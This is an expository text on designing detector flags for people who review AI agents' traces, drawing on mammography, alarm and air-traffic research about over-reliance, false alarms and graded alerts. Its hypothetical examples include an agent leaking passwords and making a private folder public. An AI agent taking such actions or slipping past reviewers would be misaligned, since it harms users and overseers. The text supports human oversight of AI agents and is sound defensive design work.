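In the folder example, a designer could put the flag beside step 41, in a central alert list or in a dialogue box. A flag beside the step lets the reviewer see the warning and the evidence together, but a reviewer who has a different run open won't see it. A central list covers all the runs, but the reviewer has to check it and then find the right step. A dialogue box can appear close to where the reviewer is looking, but it interrupts their work.

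Placing a flag near the evidence doesn't guarantee that people will take in both. A head-up display, for example, projects flight data into the pilot's view of the outside world, but pilots still have to shift their attention between the data and the scene behind it. Similarly, a reviewer could glance at a badge beside step 41 without reading the step.

The experiment that compared the table of changes with markers and replays comes closest to testing a list against flags beside the evidence, and the list did better. But the table described each change, while the markers showed only that something had changed, so the table may have done better because of its content rather than its position. Participants also had no competing duties, and Vallières and colleagues found the table useful under that condition too.

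The closest test of an interrupting dialogue is the air traffic control experiment by Imbert and colleagues. Chevrons near the aircraft were as noticeable as a darkened screen and disturbed the steering less. Unlike most dialogue boxes, neither design required people to click anything before they could continue.

None of these experiments compared a flag beside the evidence, a central list and a dialogue box while keeping the wording the same, and all of them used frequent events. In *A Non-Intrusive Alert System for Maritime Anomalies*, Matthews, Bruyn Martin and colleagues (2009) reviewed the research for a system that would point out suspicious ships without disturbing naval operators' main work. They found no paper that settled how to design one. They showed four visual designs to seven navy experts, whose feedback suggested that high-priority alerts should be more intrusive than low-priority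 ones. The advice is reasonable, but it rests on a few people's opinions of proposed designs, and Matthews and colleagues left an experimental comparison to future work.

Until someone makes that comparison, the most sensible choice seems to be the two badges from the folder example, one on the run's row in the queue and one beside step 41. Clicking the badge in the queue could open the trace at step 41, much as selecting a row in the naval table circled the aircraft. This would save the reviewer most of the effort of finding the evidence, but only if the detector has marked the right step. A dialogue box, like a darkened screen, is easiest to justify while the agent is waiting for permission to act.

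## What a flag does to anomalies it does not mark

A badge that takes the reviewer to step 41 can also draw attention away from the rest of the trace. Suppose the same agent made a private folder public at step 17, and the detector did not mark that step. A reviewer without a detector might have read all sixty steps and found the problem. With the badge, the reviewer may deal with the leaked passwords, see no other badge and close the run. This is over-reliance, or accepting a detector's mark, or the lack of one, instead of examining the trace oneself.

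Most of the experimental evidence comes from breast screening, where computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In the main experiments, students without medical training learnt to recognise a few cancerous masses and then searched hundreds or thousands of images for them.

### Correct, misplaced and missing marks

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had students search 1,000 mammograms in each condition, including 100 that contained a cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these, the box was in the wrong place in 20, and there was no box in the other 20. A box also appeared on 225 of the 900 normal images, so only about one box in five marked a cancer.

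Students missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. In one of the two experiments, they missed 6 per cent of the correctly boxed cancers and 29 per cent of cancers overall. They also raised more false alarms on normal images with a box than on those without one.

These results don't show whether people would have done better without a detector, because every condition included boxes. Two experiments in an earlier study by Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) allow a rough comparison. In one, 24 people searched 5,000 images, 2 per cent of which contained a cancer, with correct, misplaced and missing boxes in the same proportions. In the other, 24 people searched 1,000 images at the same prevalence without boxes.

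| What people saw | Cancers missed | False alarms on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| A box around the cancer | 5.6% | – |
| A box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 2.8% |
| No box, but boxes on other images | 25.8% | 2.0% |
| No boxes in the whole experiment | 10.2% | 0.2% |

Correct boxes almost halved the misses, but people shown boxes missed unboxed cancers two and a half times as often as people who never saw a box. The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because the people who saw boxes searched five times as many images and may have become tired or bored. But tiredness should have affected boxed and unboxed images alike, so it cannot easily explain the large difference between them.

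The problem was worse because the cancers were rare. When half of the images contained one, people missed at most 2.5 per cent of cancers, regardless of the box. According to Kunar, Drew and colleagues also found in 2020 that incorrect marks did more harm when targets were rare.

Participants in these experiments reported only whether an image contained a cancer, not where it was. Someone who mistook the contents of a misplaced box for a cancer therefore received credit for finding the real one. This could have had only a small effect on the 2017 results, because people reported a cancer in only 2.8 per cent of the normal images with a box. In the 2022 study, false alarms reached 30 per cent in one condition, so the students probably missed more of the cancers outside misplaced boxes than their answers suggest.

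### Why people miss unmarked targets

Marks change where people look. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tracked the eyes of untrained people as they searched for a letter T among Ls. People spent much more time on marked areas and searched the rest of the image less completely, according to *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.com. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull reported a similar effect in 1999 among military personnel looking for targets hidden in terrain. Cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones.

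Marks may also affect how people judge what they see. In the first experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), participants classified each mass they found as cancerous or benign. They were more likely to call a cancer benign when a box marked another part of the image. Kunar and Watson caution that this effect has appeared in some of their experiments but not others. If it occurs in AI oversight, a reviewer could notice the permissions change at step 17 but decide it must be harmless because the detector did not flag it.

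Reviewers can reasonably treat the absence of a flag as some evidence that an item is normal. In the 2017 experiment, 20 per cent of the images with a cancer had no box, compared with 76 per cent of the normal images, so the absence of a box divided the odds of a cancer by about 3.8. By the formula for the best criterion, a person with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 should then raise the criterion by ln(3.8)/2, or about 0.67. This would lead to more misses but fewer false alarms on unboxed images.

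The participants don't seem to have gained that advantage. Even on images without boxes, their false-alarm rate was ten times that of the people who never saw boxes, although this comparison has the same weakness as the one for misses.

### When marks lower the total

Drew told AuntMinnie.com that better detection of marked targets in his experiment was "roughly balanced by the cost of unmarked targets", which left no net benefit. Whether a detector helps overall depends on how many anomalies it marks and how well people find the others. Let a be the share of anomalies it marks correctly, H_m the reviewer's hit rate on those, and H_u the hit rate on all other anomalies. The overall hit rate is

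H = aH_m + (1 − a)H_u

If H_0 is the hit rate without a detector, adding marks increases the number of anomalies found when

a > (H_0 − H_u) / (H_m − H_u)

In the 2017 results, H_m is 94.4 per cent and H_0 is 89.8 per cent. Misplaced and missing boxes were equally common, so H_u is the average of their two hit rates, or 79.7 per cent. The detector therefore has to mark at least 69 per cent of cancers correctly to be of any help. The boxes marked 60 per cent, so people found about 88.5 per cent of cancers with them and 89.8 per cent without them. This suggests that the boxes did little good, but the difference is too small to show that they did harm, given the differences between the experiments and the small number of participants.

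A detector with better coverage would help more if people searched the unmarked images as carefully as before. But they may search less carefully when it rarely fails, as people did in the 1993 flight simulation when the automation's reliability was constant. The table compares the 2017 hit rate on unmarked cancers with an invented rate of 40 per cent. Without marks, people would find 89.8 per cent of the cancers.

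| Cancers marked correctly | Total found if people find 79.7% of the others | Total found if people find 40% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88.5% | 72.6% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| 90% | 92.9% | 89.0% |
| 95% | 93.7% | 91.7% |

If people came to rely on the detector that heavily, even one that marked nine in ten cancers would leave them slightly worse off than having no detector.

The total also treats all anomalies as equally harmful. At 90 per cent coverage and the 2017 hit rates, out of every 100 anomalies, marks would help people find about 4.1 more of the marked ones but make them miss about 1.0 more of the unmarked ones. Marks would then increase the total harm if an unmarked anomaly did more than about four times as much damage as a marked one. This could happen in AI oversight, because a detector trained on past failures may mark many minor permission errors and miss a new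 kind of attack.

A detector may also mostly mark anomalies that people would have found anyway. Its marks can then do little to improve detection of those anomalies, but can still distract people from the ones they find difficult. An organisation should therefore compare hit rates with and without marks, separately for the anomalies its detector catches and the ones it misses.

Marks look much more useful when reviewers can't examine everything, unlike in the mammogram experiments, where people saw every image. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 agent runs, has time to open 100, and finds 90 per cent of the anomalies in the runs they open. If they choose runs at random, they find 9 per cent of all anomalies. If the detector flags 100 runs that contain 60 per cent of the anomalies and they open those, they find 54 per cent. They miss every anomaly in the unflagged runs, but they would have found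 few of those by choosing at random. Marks are therefore more likely to reduce the number of anomalies found when a reviewer would otherwise have read the whole trace than when the queue is too long for anyone to finish.

### Showing marks after a first look

One way to limit over-reliance is to have reviewers search first and see the detector's marks afterwards. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, calls this second-reader detection and notes that it lets radiologists first search as they usually do. Marks that appear with the image could change the search from the start. According to Kunar, American rules require radiologists to first view a mammogram without marks.

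Kunar compared these arrangements in two experiments with 20 students each. In the first, boxes appeared either with the image or only if students asked for them after giving an answer. In the second, boxes appeared either with the image or after every first answer, which students could then change.

| Experiment | When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the image | 26% | 30% |
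| First | On request | 32% | 17% |
| Second | With the image | 29% | No reliable difference |
| Second | After a first answer | 21% | No reliable difference |

Students who could ask for the boxes did so on 34 per cent of trials. They were not reliably more likely to ask when the image contained a cancer, so they seem to have been poor judges of when they needed help. They avoided many misleading boxes by not asking, which probably explains why they raised fewer false alarms, but they also lost the benefit of the correct boxes.

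Other researchers have had better results when marks appear only on request. Kunar cites a study by Hupse and colleagues in which people reading mammograms detected masses better when they could call up the software's findings than when prompts appeared automatically. However, cancers were common in that study. In letter-search studies by Drew and colleagues, points for good performance may have encouraged people to consult the marks more often. An optional "check with detector" button may therefore work only if reviewers have a good reason to press it.

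Students missed fewer cancers overall when the boxes appeared after their first answer instead of with the image. The delay reduced misses when the box was in the wrong place, but increased them from 6 to 11 per cent when the box was correct. Kunar suggests that people who had already decided there was no cancer were more inclined to dismiss a box that contradicted them. When an image had no box, the timing made no reliable difference.

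A more accurate detector could therefore reverse the result. If it correctly marked 95 of every 100 cancers, and delaying the marks still reduced detection of these by five percentage points, reviewers would miss almost five more marked cancers. Only five cancers would be unmarked, so the delay would have to lead reviewers to find nearly all of them to offset that loss.

It is also doubtful that the students actually found the extra cancers. Images that would get a misplaced box did not differ from images that would get none until the boxes appeared, so a better first search should have reduced misses on both. Misses fell reliably only on images that later got a misplaced box. Students also spent about half a second on their second answer, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, so they can hardly have searched the whole image again.

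Kunar's explanation is that students trusted the software to have seen something they had missed. If so, some of them changed their answer to "cancer" because of a box around healthy tissue. This could still help in a clinic, where the patient would return for more tests. But a person reviewing an AI system who halted a run because of a false badge at step 30 might clear that step, restart the run and never find the real problem at step 17.

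The main objection to delayed marks is that people may search less thoroughly the first time if they know the marks are coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, call this a safety-net effect. Kunar reports that eye tracking by Du-Crow and colleagues supported this objection, because people looked at less of the image in their first search than when they had no detector.

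Kunar replies that students missed fewer cancers in total when the marks came later. This supports delaying marks if an organisation is going to use them, but it doesn't refute the objection, because the first search could be less thorough than an unaided one and still lead to better results than seeing the marks immediately. To settle this, an experiment would have to compare the answers of people who never see marks with the first answers of people who expect them.

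For AI agents, an interface could show a badge on the run in the queue but hide the badge beside step 41 until the reviewer has read the trace and recorded a first judgement. This would only partly reproduce an unaided search, because the reviewer would still know from the queue that something might be wrong. Reading the whole trace first would also take a lot of time on long runs. The delay makes most sense for finished runs where missing an anomaly would have serious consequences, and least sense when an agent is about to do something irreversible.

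### Warnings and wording

Telling people that a detector makes mistakes has had limited success. In three experiments with 40 participants each, Kunar and Watson told half the participants about the benefits of the boxes and the other half about the risks. In the first, a sentence warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer had no detectable effect.

The second experiment used a much stronger warning. One group read that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them, while the other read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. Half of the images contained a cancer. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms on normal images with a box. They did no worse on correctly boxed cancers, perhaps because a bright red box is hard to ignore even when people try.

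When only 10 per cent of the images contained a cancer, the same warning reduced false alarms but not misses. It did not detectably help people find cancers in images without a box in either experiment. This is a serious limitation for AI oversight, where anomalies are rare and a detector often fails by marking nothing. The experiments had no group with neutral instructions, so the praise in the other group's instructions may have caused part of the difference.

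Reviewers can over-rely on an alert even when it doesn't mark the image. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box with a short message beside the mammogram. Their 152 participants each searched 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the cancers and raised false alarms on 90 of the 270 normal images. Four groups saw different messages.

| Suspicious images | Other images |
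|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | No message |
| "Cancer Likely" | No message |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only the suspicious ones did. The gap in misses between images the software flagged and images it did not was also larger. An AI interface that puts a green tick on every step the detector passes would probably have a similar effect. Reviewers could easily take a tick to mean that someone has checked the step, when the detector has only failed to find anything wrong.

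The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers overall, with no detectable increase in false alarms. The definite wording also led to a larger gap in detection between marked and unmarked cancers than "Cancer Likely" did. A large gap is not enough to show that a detector does harm, because the gap can grow when people find more of the marked cancers as well as when they miss more of the others.

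The evidence about wording is weaker than the evidence about messages on every image. In the group that saw "Cancer Likely" or nothing, people missed more cancers with the message than without it. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this, and their experiment had no group without a detector. The experiment is too little evidence for making every AI flag sound certain, especially if most of the flags are false.

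### Trained readers

Students may rely on marks more than professionals do because they know less about what to look for. But marks can affect radiologists too. Kunar and Watson describe a study by Zheng and colleagues in which eight radiologists detected fewer abnormalities in areas without a mark. They also report that in a study by Hupse and colleagues, more experienced readers relied less on prompts.

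Professionals can also rely too little on a detector. PSNet's *Clinically missed cancer* (2015), which summarizes a study by Nishikawa and colleagues, reports that the software helped radiologists make fewer errors, although they ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts. A reviewer could make both mistakes in the same trace, by dismissing a correct badge at step 41 and assuming step 17 is normal because it has no badge.

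Results from screening programmes are mixed. Patterson and Kunar cite a large study by Lehman and colleagues in which radiologists who used the older kind of software performed no better than those who did not. Either over-reliance or ignored prompts could have cancelled out the benefit of correct marks, and screening results alone can't separate the two. Patterson and Kunar also cite more recent research by Ng and colleagues, in which AI served as an additional reader and the results were at least as good as those of two human readers. In this arrangement, a second person examines the case when the first reader and the AI disagree, so a missing mark alone does not overrule a reader who has found something.

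### Doubtful passages in AI-written text

The same trade-off could arise when an interface highlights doubtful passages in a language model's text. Suppose a model summarises a contract in thirty sentences and the interface highlights the three the model was least confident in. A reader may check those three against the contract and skim the rest. If the model has confidently given the wrong termination date in an unhighlighted sentence, the highlights could make the reader less likely to find the error.

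Whether highlights do more good than harm depends on how the reader would have checked the summary without them. They can do more harm to the review of a lawyer who would have compared every sentence with the contract than to that of a busy manager who would have checked three at random. They help the manager as long as they find errors better than random checks do. Highlights can't show either reader a clause that the summary leaves out, just as a flag can't mark a step that an agent never took.

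Highlighting only the doubtful sentences seems safer than colouring every sentence green, amber or red. Green would resemble the "Cancer Absent" messages, and readers might treat it as proof that a sentence is correct. This inference comes from mammograms that people searched in a second or two, so it may not hold for someone who reads slowly and checks sources.

A direct test would be to plant the same errors in several copies of a text and give them to three groups of readers. The first group would see no highlights, the second would see the errors highlighted, and the third would see highlights only on correct sentences. If the third group found fewer errors than the first, the highlights would have caused them to miss errors elsewhere in the text. Readers would have to point to each error and explain what is wrong with it, so that a lucky guess that the text contains an error would not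 count as finding one. A study that recorded only the total number of errors found, or the time readers took, could show an improvement even if readers missed more of the unhighlighted errors.

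## False alarms and the reviewer's response to a flag

Reviewers can also trust a detector too little, especially after opening dozens of harmless runs because of its badges. When anomalies are rare, even a detector that seldom flags a normal action raises far more false flags than true ones.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose that AI agents take 10,000 actions in a day and that 10 of these are anomalies. A detector has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It flags 9 of the anomalies and about 500 of the 9,990 normal actions. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that mark a real anomaly, is therefore only about 1.8 per cent. For a prevalence p, a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F,

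PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

A flag multiplies the odds that an action is an anomaly by H/F, which is 18 in this example. But the odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 56.

If the detector kept its hit rate and its false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent, it would raise about 10 false flags and the PPV would be 47 per cent. This would take a much better detector, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.4 instead of 2.9. Making the threshold stricter without improving the detector also removes true flags, as the table shows for a d′ of 2.9.

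| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | PPV | Anomalies not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 7.3 | 100 | 6.8% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 10 | 30% | 5.7 |
| 0.01% | 2.1 | 1 | 68% | 7.9 |

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that a warning system's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alarms that are real, is often low even when the detector is very sensitive and the threshold is very strict.

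The number of false flags added for each extra anomaly flagged also rises as the threshold is relaxed. It is about 31 when the false-alarm rate goes from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and about 230 when the rate goes from 1 to 5 per cent.

Gathering more evidence about flagged actions can remove most false flags while keeping most true ones, which adjusting the threshold cannot do. Suppose a second automated check examines only the flagged actions, keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 5 per cent of the false ones, and makes its errors independently of the first detector. About 8 true flags and 25 false ones would remain, giving a PPV of 24 per cent. The gain would be smaller if both checks looked for the same warning signs, because they would make many of the same errors.

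Flags can be useful even when PPV is low. Without a detector, a reviewer who opened actions at random would need to check about 1,000 for each anomaly found. With a detector whose PPV is 1.8 per cent, the reviewer would need to check about 56 flagged actions. If preventing the harm from one anomaly is worth more than 56 checks, the reviewer should open every flag, though people may not do so in practice.

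### How people answer unreliable alarms

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond to alarms more slowly, or ignore them, after many false ones. It differs from habituation, which can weaken responses even when the warnings are valid.

Most people respond gradually less often as alarms become less reliable. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90 per cent of participants used probability matching, answering alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. The other 10 per cent or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

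Probability matching is rarely the best strategy. If two flags look the same and one is worth opening, so is the other. A reviewer with enough time should therefore open all such flags or none. A reviewer who opens 30 per cent of them finds only 30 per cent of the anomalies flagged.

If reviewers match in this way, they can find more anomalies under a stricter threshold, even though the detector flags fewer. Suppose they always recognise an anomaly once they open it. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, they would open 1.8 per cent of the 9 true flags and find about 0.16 anomalies a day. At 0.1 per cent, they would open 30 per cent of the 4.3 true flags and find about 1.3 a day. At 0.01 per cent they would find about 1.5, but at 0.001 per cent they would find only 0.8 because the detector flags so few anomalies.

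This calculation extrapolates far beyond a laboratory finding. Reviewers can often tell from a badge's text whether a flag deserves attention, and they may not follow the same rule when fewer than one flag in fifty is true. The calculation still shows why an organisation should choose a threshold by counting the anomalies that reviewers find at each setting, not just those the detector flags.

### Compliance and reliance

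An alarm system can affect behaviour even when it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to do what an alert calls for, from reliance, the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A reviewer complies by opening a flagged run and relies on the detector by leaving unflagged runs alone.

In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If a detector raises many false alarms but never misses an anomaly, a reviewer has good reason to doubt its flags but can still trust that unflagged cases are normal.

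When anomalies are rare, however, reviewers can learn less about the detector from unflagged actions than it seems. In the example with 500 false flags, only one of about 9,500 unflagged actions is an anomaly. But even if the detector flagged nothing, 99.9 per cent of unflagged actions would be harmless. A reviewer who spot-checks unflagged actions and finds nothing wrong therefore learns very little about the detector's hit rate.

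### Whether false alarms or misses do more harm

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared misses and false alarms directly. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that sounded an alarm for every fault. The other two groups had aids that made 32 errors each, all misses for one group and all false alarms for the other, and these students knew which kind to expect.

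| Aid | Sensitivity (d′) | Response time on trials with a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |
| 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |

False alarms did more harm to detection. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms detected faults less accurately and more slowly than students with no aid. They still reported 93 per cent of the faults that set off an alarm, so the cry-wolf effect appeared mainly as a delay while they checked the gauge. They also accepted about a third of the false alarms as real faults.

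False alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a fault, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. But on silent trials they steered worse than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but had no detectable effect on compliance.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses. The frequent alarms may also have distracted the students from steering. Or the students may have looked at the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alarm quickly, though their slow responses count against this.

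The experiment compared equal numbers of misses and false alarms, whereas the AI example has 500 false alarms and one miss. More than half of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were true, so the experiment may understate how much reviewers would distrust flags with a PPV of 1.8 per cent. The effect sizes are also uncertain because each group had only eight students before one exclusion.

Other evidence favours accepting more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, concluded that miss-prone alerts harm performance and that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved it. The two studies don't support a general rule about which error is worse. Most detectors of rare anomalies also produce far more than four false alarms per miss, unless they miss many anomalies.

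### The 70 per cent reliability threshold

Under one rule of thumb, an automated aid must be right at least 70 per cent of the time to help its user. The rule comes from a 2007 review in which Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77 per cent.

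Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the American aviation regulator, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They measured the size of each effect in standard deviations (d) instead of scoring its statistical significance, which depends heavily on the number of participants. Their line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The aids' estimated effect crosses zero at 65 per cent reliability, but the confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 per cent. Reliability accounted for only 24 per cent of the variation in the aids' effects.

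Even this crossing point depends on very little evidence. Only two of the twelve studies found that an aid made performance worse, and Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point without them. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was a published version of the joystick experiment.

Overall reliability is also the wrong measure for rare anomalies, because it is the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, and nearly all cases are normal. The detector with 500 false flags classifies about 95 per cent of the 10,000 actions correctly, and one that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 per cent correctly, so both would easily pass the 70 per cent test.

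Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they assessed software that warns air traffic controllers about possible conflicts between aircraft. The software's reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, but below the interval when they excluded those pairs.

The PPV seems a more useful measure, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable relation between it and the benefit of an aid. In one study they included, by St. John and Manes, only 23 per cent of the marks were correct, yet people still searched displays much better with the marks than without them. Checking a marked place in a display may take only a glance, so false marks waste little effort. Opening an agent's trace takes far more effort, and the PPV that flags need to be useful depends on how much effort each check takes.

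### Flags that show likelihood

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms, which use several levels to show how likely a problem is. An ordinary alarm gives the same signal for a borderline case and a near-certain one. With a graded alarm, people can respond to the likely cases and be more selective about the rest. A false alarm may also damage trust less if the signal indicated only a possible problem.

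*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals while a control system inspected 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. The students had to decide whether to repair each container and could not check whether the system was right. The three versions of the system each raised 68 alerts and had the same sensitivity.

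| System | Alert colour | Share of alerts that were true | Alerts | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alert level | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Two alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Two alert levels | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Three alert levels | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| Three alert levels | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two alert levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ reliably.

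The response rates help to explain this. If students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, then with one alert level they would have made about 22 needless repairs and repaired about 16 faulty containers. With two levels, the figures would have been about 10 and 18; with three, about 9 and 20. Grading mainly shifted their responses towards alerts that were more likely to be true. With about 15 students per group, a small reduction in misses could have gone undetected.

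Students treated the lowest of the three alert levels almost as if it were no alert, which may mean they had simplified the system to "respond" and "ignore". Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit might have come from a stricter threshold rather than the extra level. They cite earlier work by Merkel and Wiczorek in which a stricter threshold made people comply with more of the alarms without increasing total misses. If so, a designer could remove the flags least likely to be correct and get much the same result with a simpler display.

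People also make poor use of more precise information about certainty. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave participants a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. Even when the aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, participants combined its judgement with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. Showing a score such as 0.83 with a flag therefore does not guarantee that a reviewer will give it the right weight.

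### The subway X-ray experiment

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether graded alarms work better with some detectors than with others. Students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons and other forbidden items, which appeared in 30 per cent of the images. Each student used three types of alarm with a simulated detector whose accuracy was fixed at 70, 80 or 90 per cent.

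The binary alarm labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for uncertain cases. The automated decision gave the same advice as the binary alarm but hid the images it classified as safe. Zhou left this third type out of the performance analysis because students who never saw some images faced a different task.

With the binary alarm, students did better as the detector became more reliable. With the graded alarm, their sensitivity rose between 70 and 80 per cent reliability but fell at 90 per cent, to a d′ of 1.87. The detector alone had a d′ of 2.56, so students would have done better if they had treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". The binary alarm was reliably better than the graded one only at the 90 per cent level.

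Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable detectors and binary alarms suit more reliable ones. The performance results support only the advice about more reliable detectors, because performance did not differ reliably between the two alarms at 70 or 80 per cent reliability. The case for graded alarms at 70 per cent comes from interviews and from trust ratings that also did not differ reliably between the alarms.

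Each reliability level had only six students, so two or three unusual people could have produced the drop at 90 per cent. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one of the exclusions. The conference's online abstract for *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* also reports an overall difference between the two alarms that the full paper does not. The result is a reason to test graded flags before using them, but it is too weak to justify choosing one design over another.

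An AI oversight tool could easily hide unflagged runs, as the automated decision hid unflagged images. At 70 per cent reliability, it would have hidden 9 of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images, and students using that detector found this unacceptable. At 90 per cent, it would still have hidden 3 of the 30, which students would have had no chance to catch, but they rated it more highly than either of the other alarms.

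### Tens of thousands of alerts a day

When alerts far outnumber reviewers, the reviewers may stop using them. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a group at Carnegie Mellon University that checks up to five million data points a day for disease outbreaks and reporting errors. When the group tried automatic alerts for unusual values, it got tens of thousands a day. Its three reviewers abandoned the alerts and went back to inspecting charts by hand, guided partly by what they had heard on the news.

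There were too many alerts, and they all looked equally important, so reviewers could not tell where to start or when to stop. If the alerts they opened were uninteresting, they couldn't tell whether it was a quiet day or the thresholds were wrong. Engineers would have had to keep adjusting the thresholds as the data changed.

Joshi and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a ranking. Their software scores each data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect and lists the most surprising first. Reviewers work down the list until the results no longer seem worth the effort. The finished system also has filters, maps of where unusual data are concentrated, and charts that show each value in context.

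In a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast with the finished system as with manual inspection, which they had been using because they had already given up on the alerts. The finished system was also about five times as fast as a bare ranked list, so the maps, filters and charts seem to have helped a lot. The ranking itself probably accounts for much of the remaining gain, although the group introduced the changes one after another and the data differed from month to month.

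Speed is also an incomplete measure of success. Reviewers recorded as many as 49 events in a session, compared with one or two when they worked by hand, and made no later corrections to their records. But nobody had a full list of the real events, so the evaluation could not measure what share the reviewers missed. There were only three reviewers, who chose how long to work and had helped shape the system.

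Ranking actions by score does not make a detector more accurate. With the detector from the first example, a reviewer who opened the 20 highest-scoring actions each day would find about five of the ten anomalies, the same as with a threshold that produced 20 flags. But with a ranking, the cut-off depends on the reviewer's available time, so a sudden increase in high scores cannot fill the queue with more flags than anyone can open. Some actions will rank highest even on a day without anomalies, so reviewers need to see the scores as well as the order. Someone should also sometimes check actions from further down the list.

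### What salience can do when most flags are false

When most flags are false, as with the lax detector in the earlier example, a brighter badge mostly makes false flags harder to ignore. Suppose reviewers notice 80 per cent of the 509 daily flags and a brighter badge raises this to 100 per cent. They would notice about two more true flags and 100 more false ones a day.

If Dixon and colleagues are right that false alarms damage trust because they are so noticeable, reviewers could come to distrust the detector sooner with a bright, pulsing badge than with a quiet one. No experiment covered here varied both the salience and the PPV of flags, so this is a guess.

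Salience is more useful for separating the flags most likely to be correct from the rest. With the same detector, an interface could put a strong badge on actions that pass the strict threshold, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and a small grey mark on the other flagged actions. Reviewers would see about 14 strong badges a day, 4 of them correct, and could reasonably open them all.

Nearly half of the anomalies would still be among the 494 actions with grey marks, and fewer than one in a hundred of those actions is an anomaly. Brighter marks would not help reviewers tell these anomalies from the false alarms. To find more anomalies, the organisation would need a better detector, a second check that uses different evidence, or enough reviewers to review the grey-marked actions too.

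## Repeated warnings and approval requests

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. Because it requires only repetition, a reviewer can stop reading flags even if every flag is correct and the shift has just begun. Distrust comes from a detector's record of false alarms, and tiredness from time spent working. All three make people respond less, so a falling response rate doesn't show which one caused it.

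Habituation, distrust and tiredness have different remedies, which gives a way to tell them apart. Changing a warning's appearance should revive a habituated response, because the reviewer has got used to one particular sight. It should do little for distrust, because the detector's flags are still just as likely to be false. A night's rest helps with tiredness and partly with habituation, but it doesn't change what a reviewer has learnt about how often the flags are false. The test isn't perfect, because a new appearance can also relieve boredom.

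### Warnings that change their appearance

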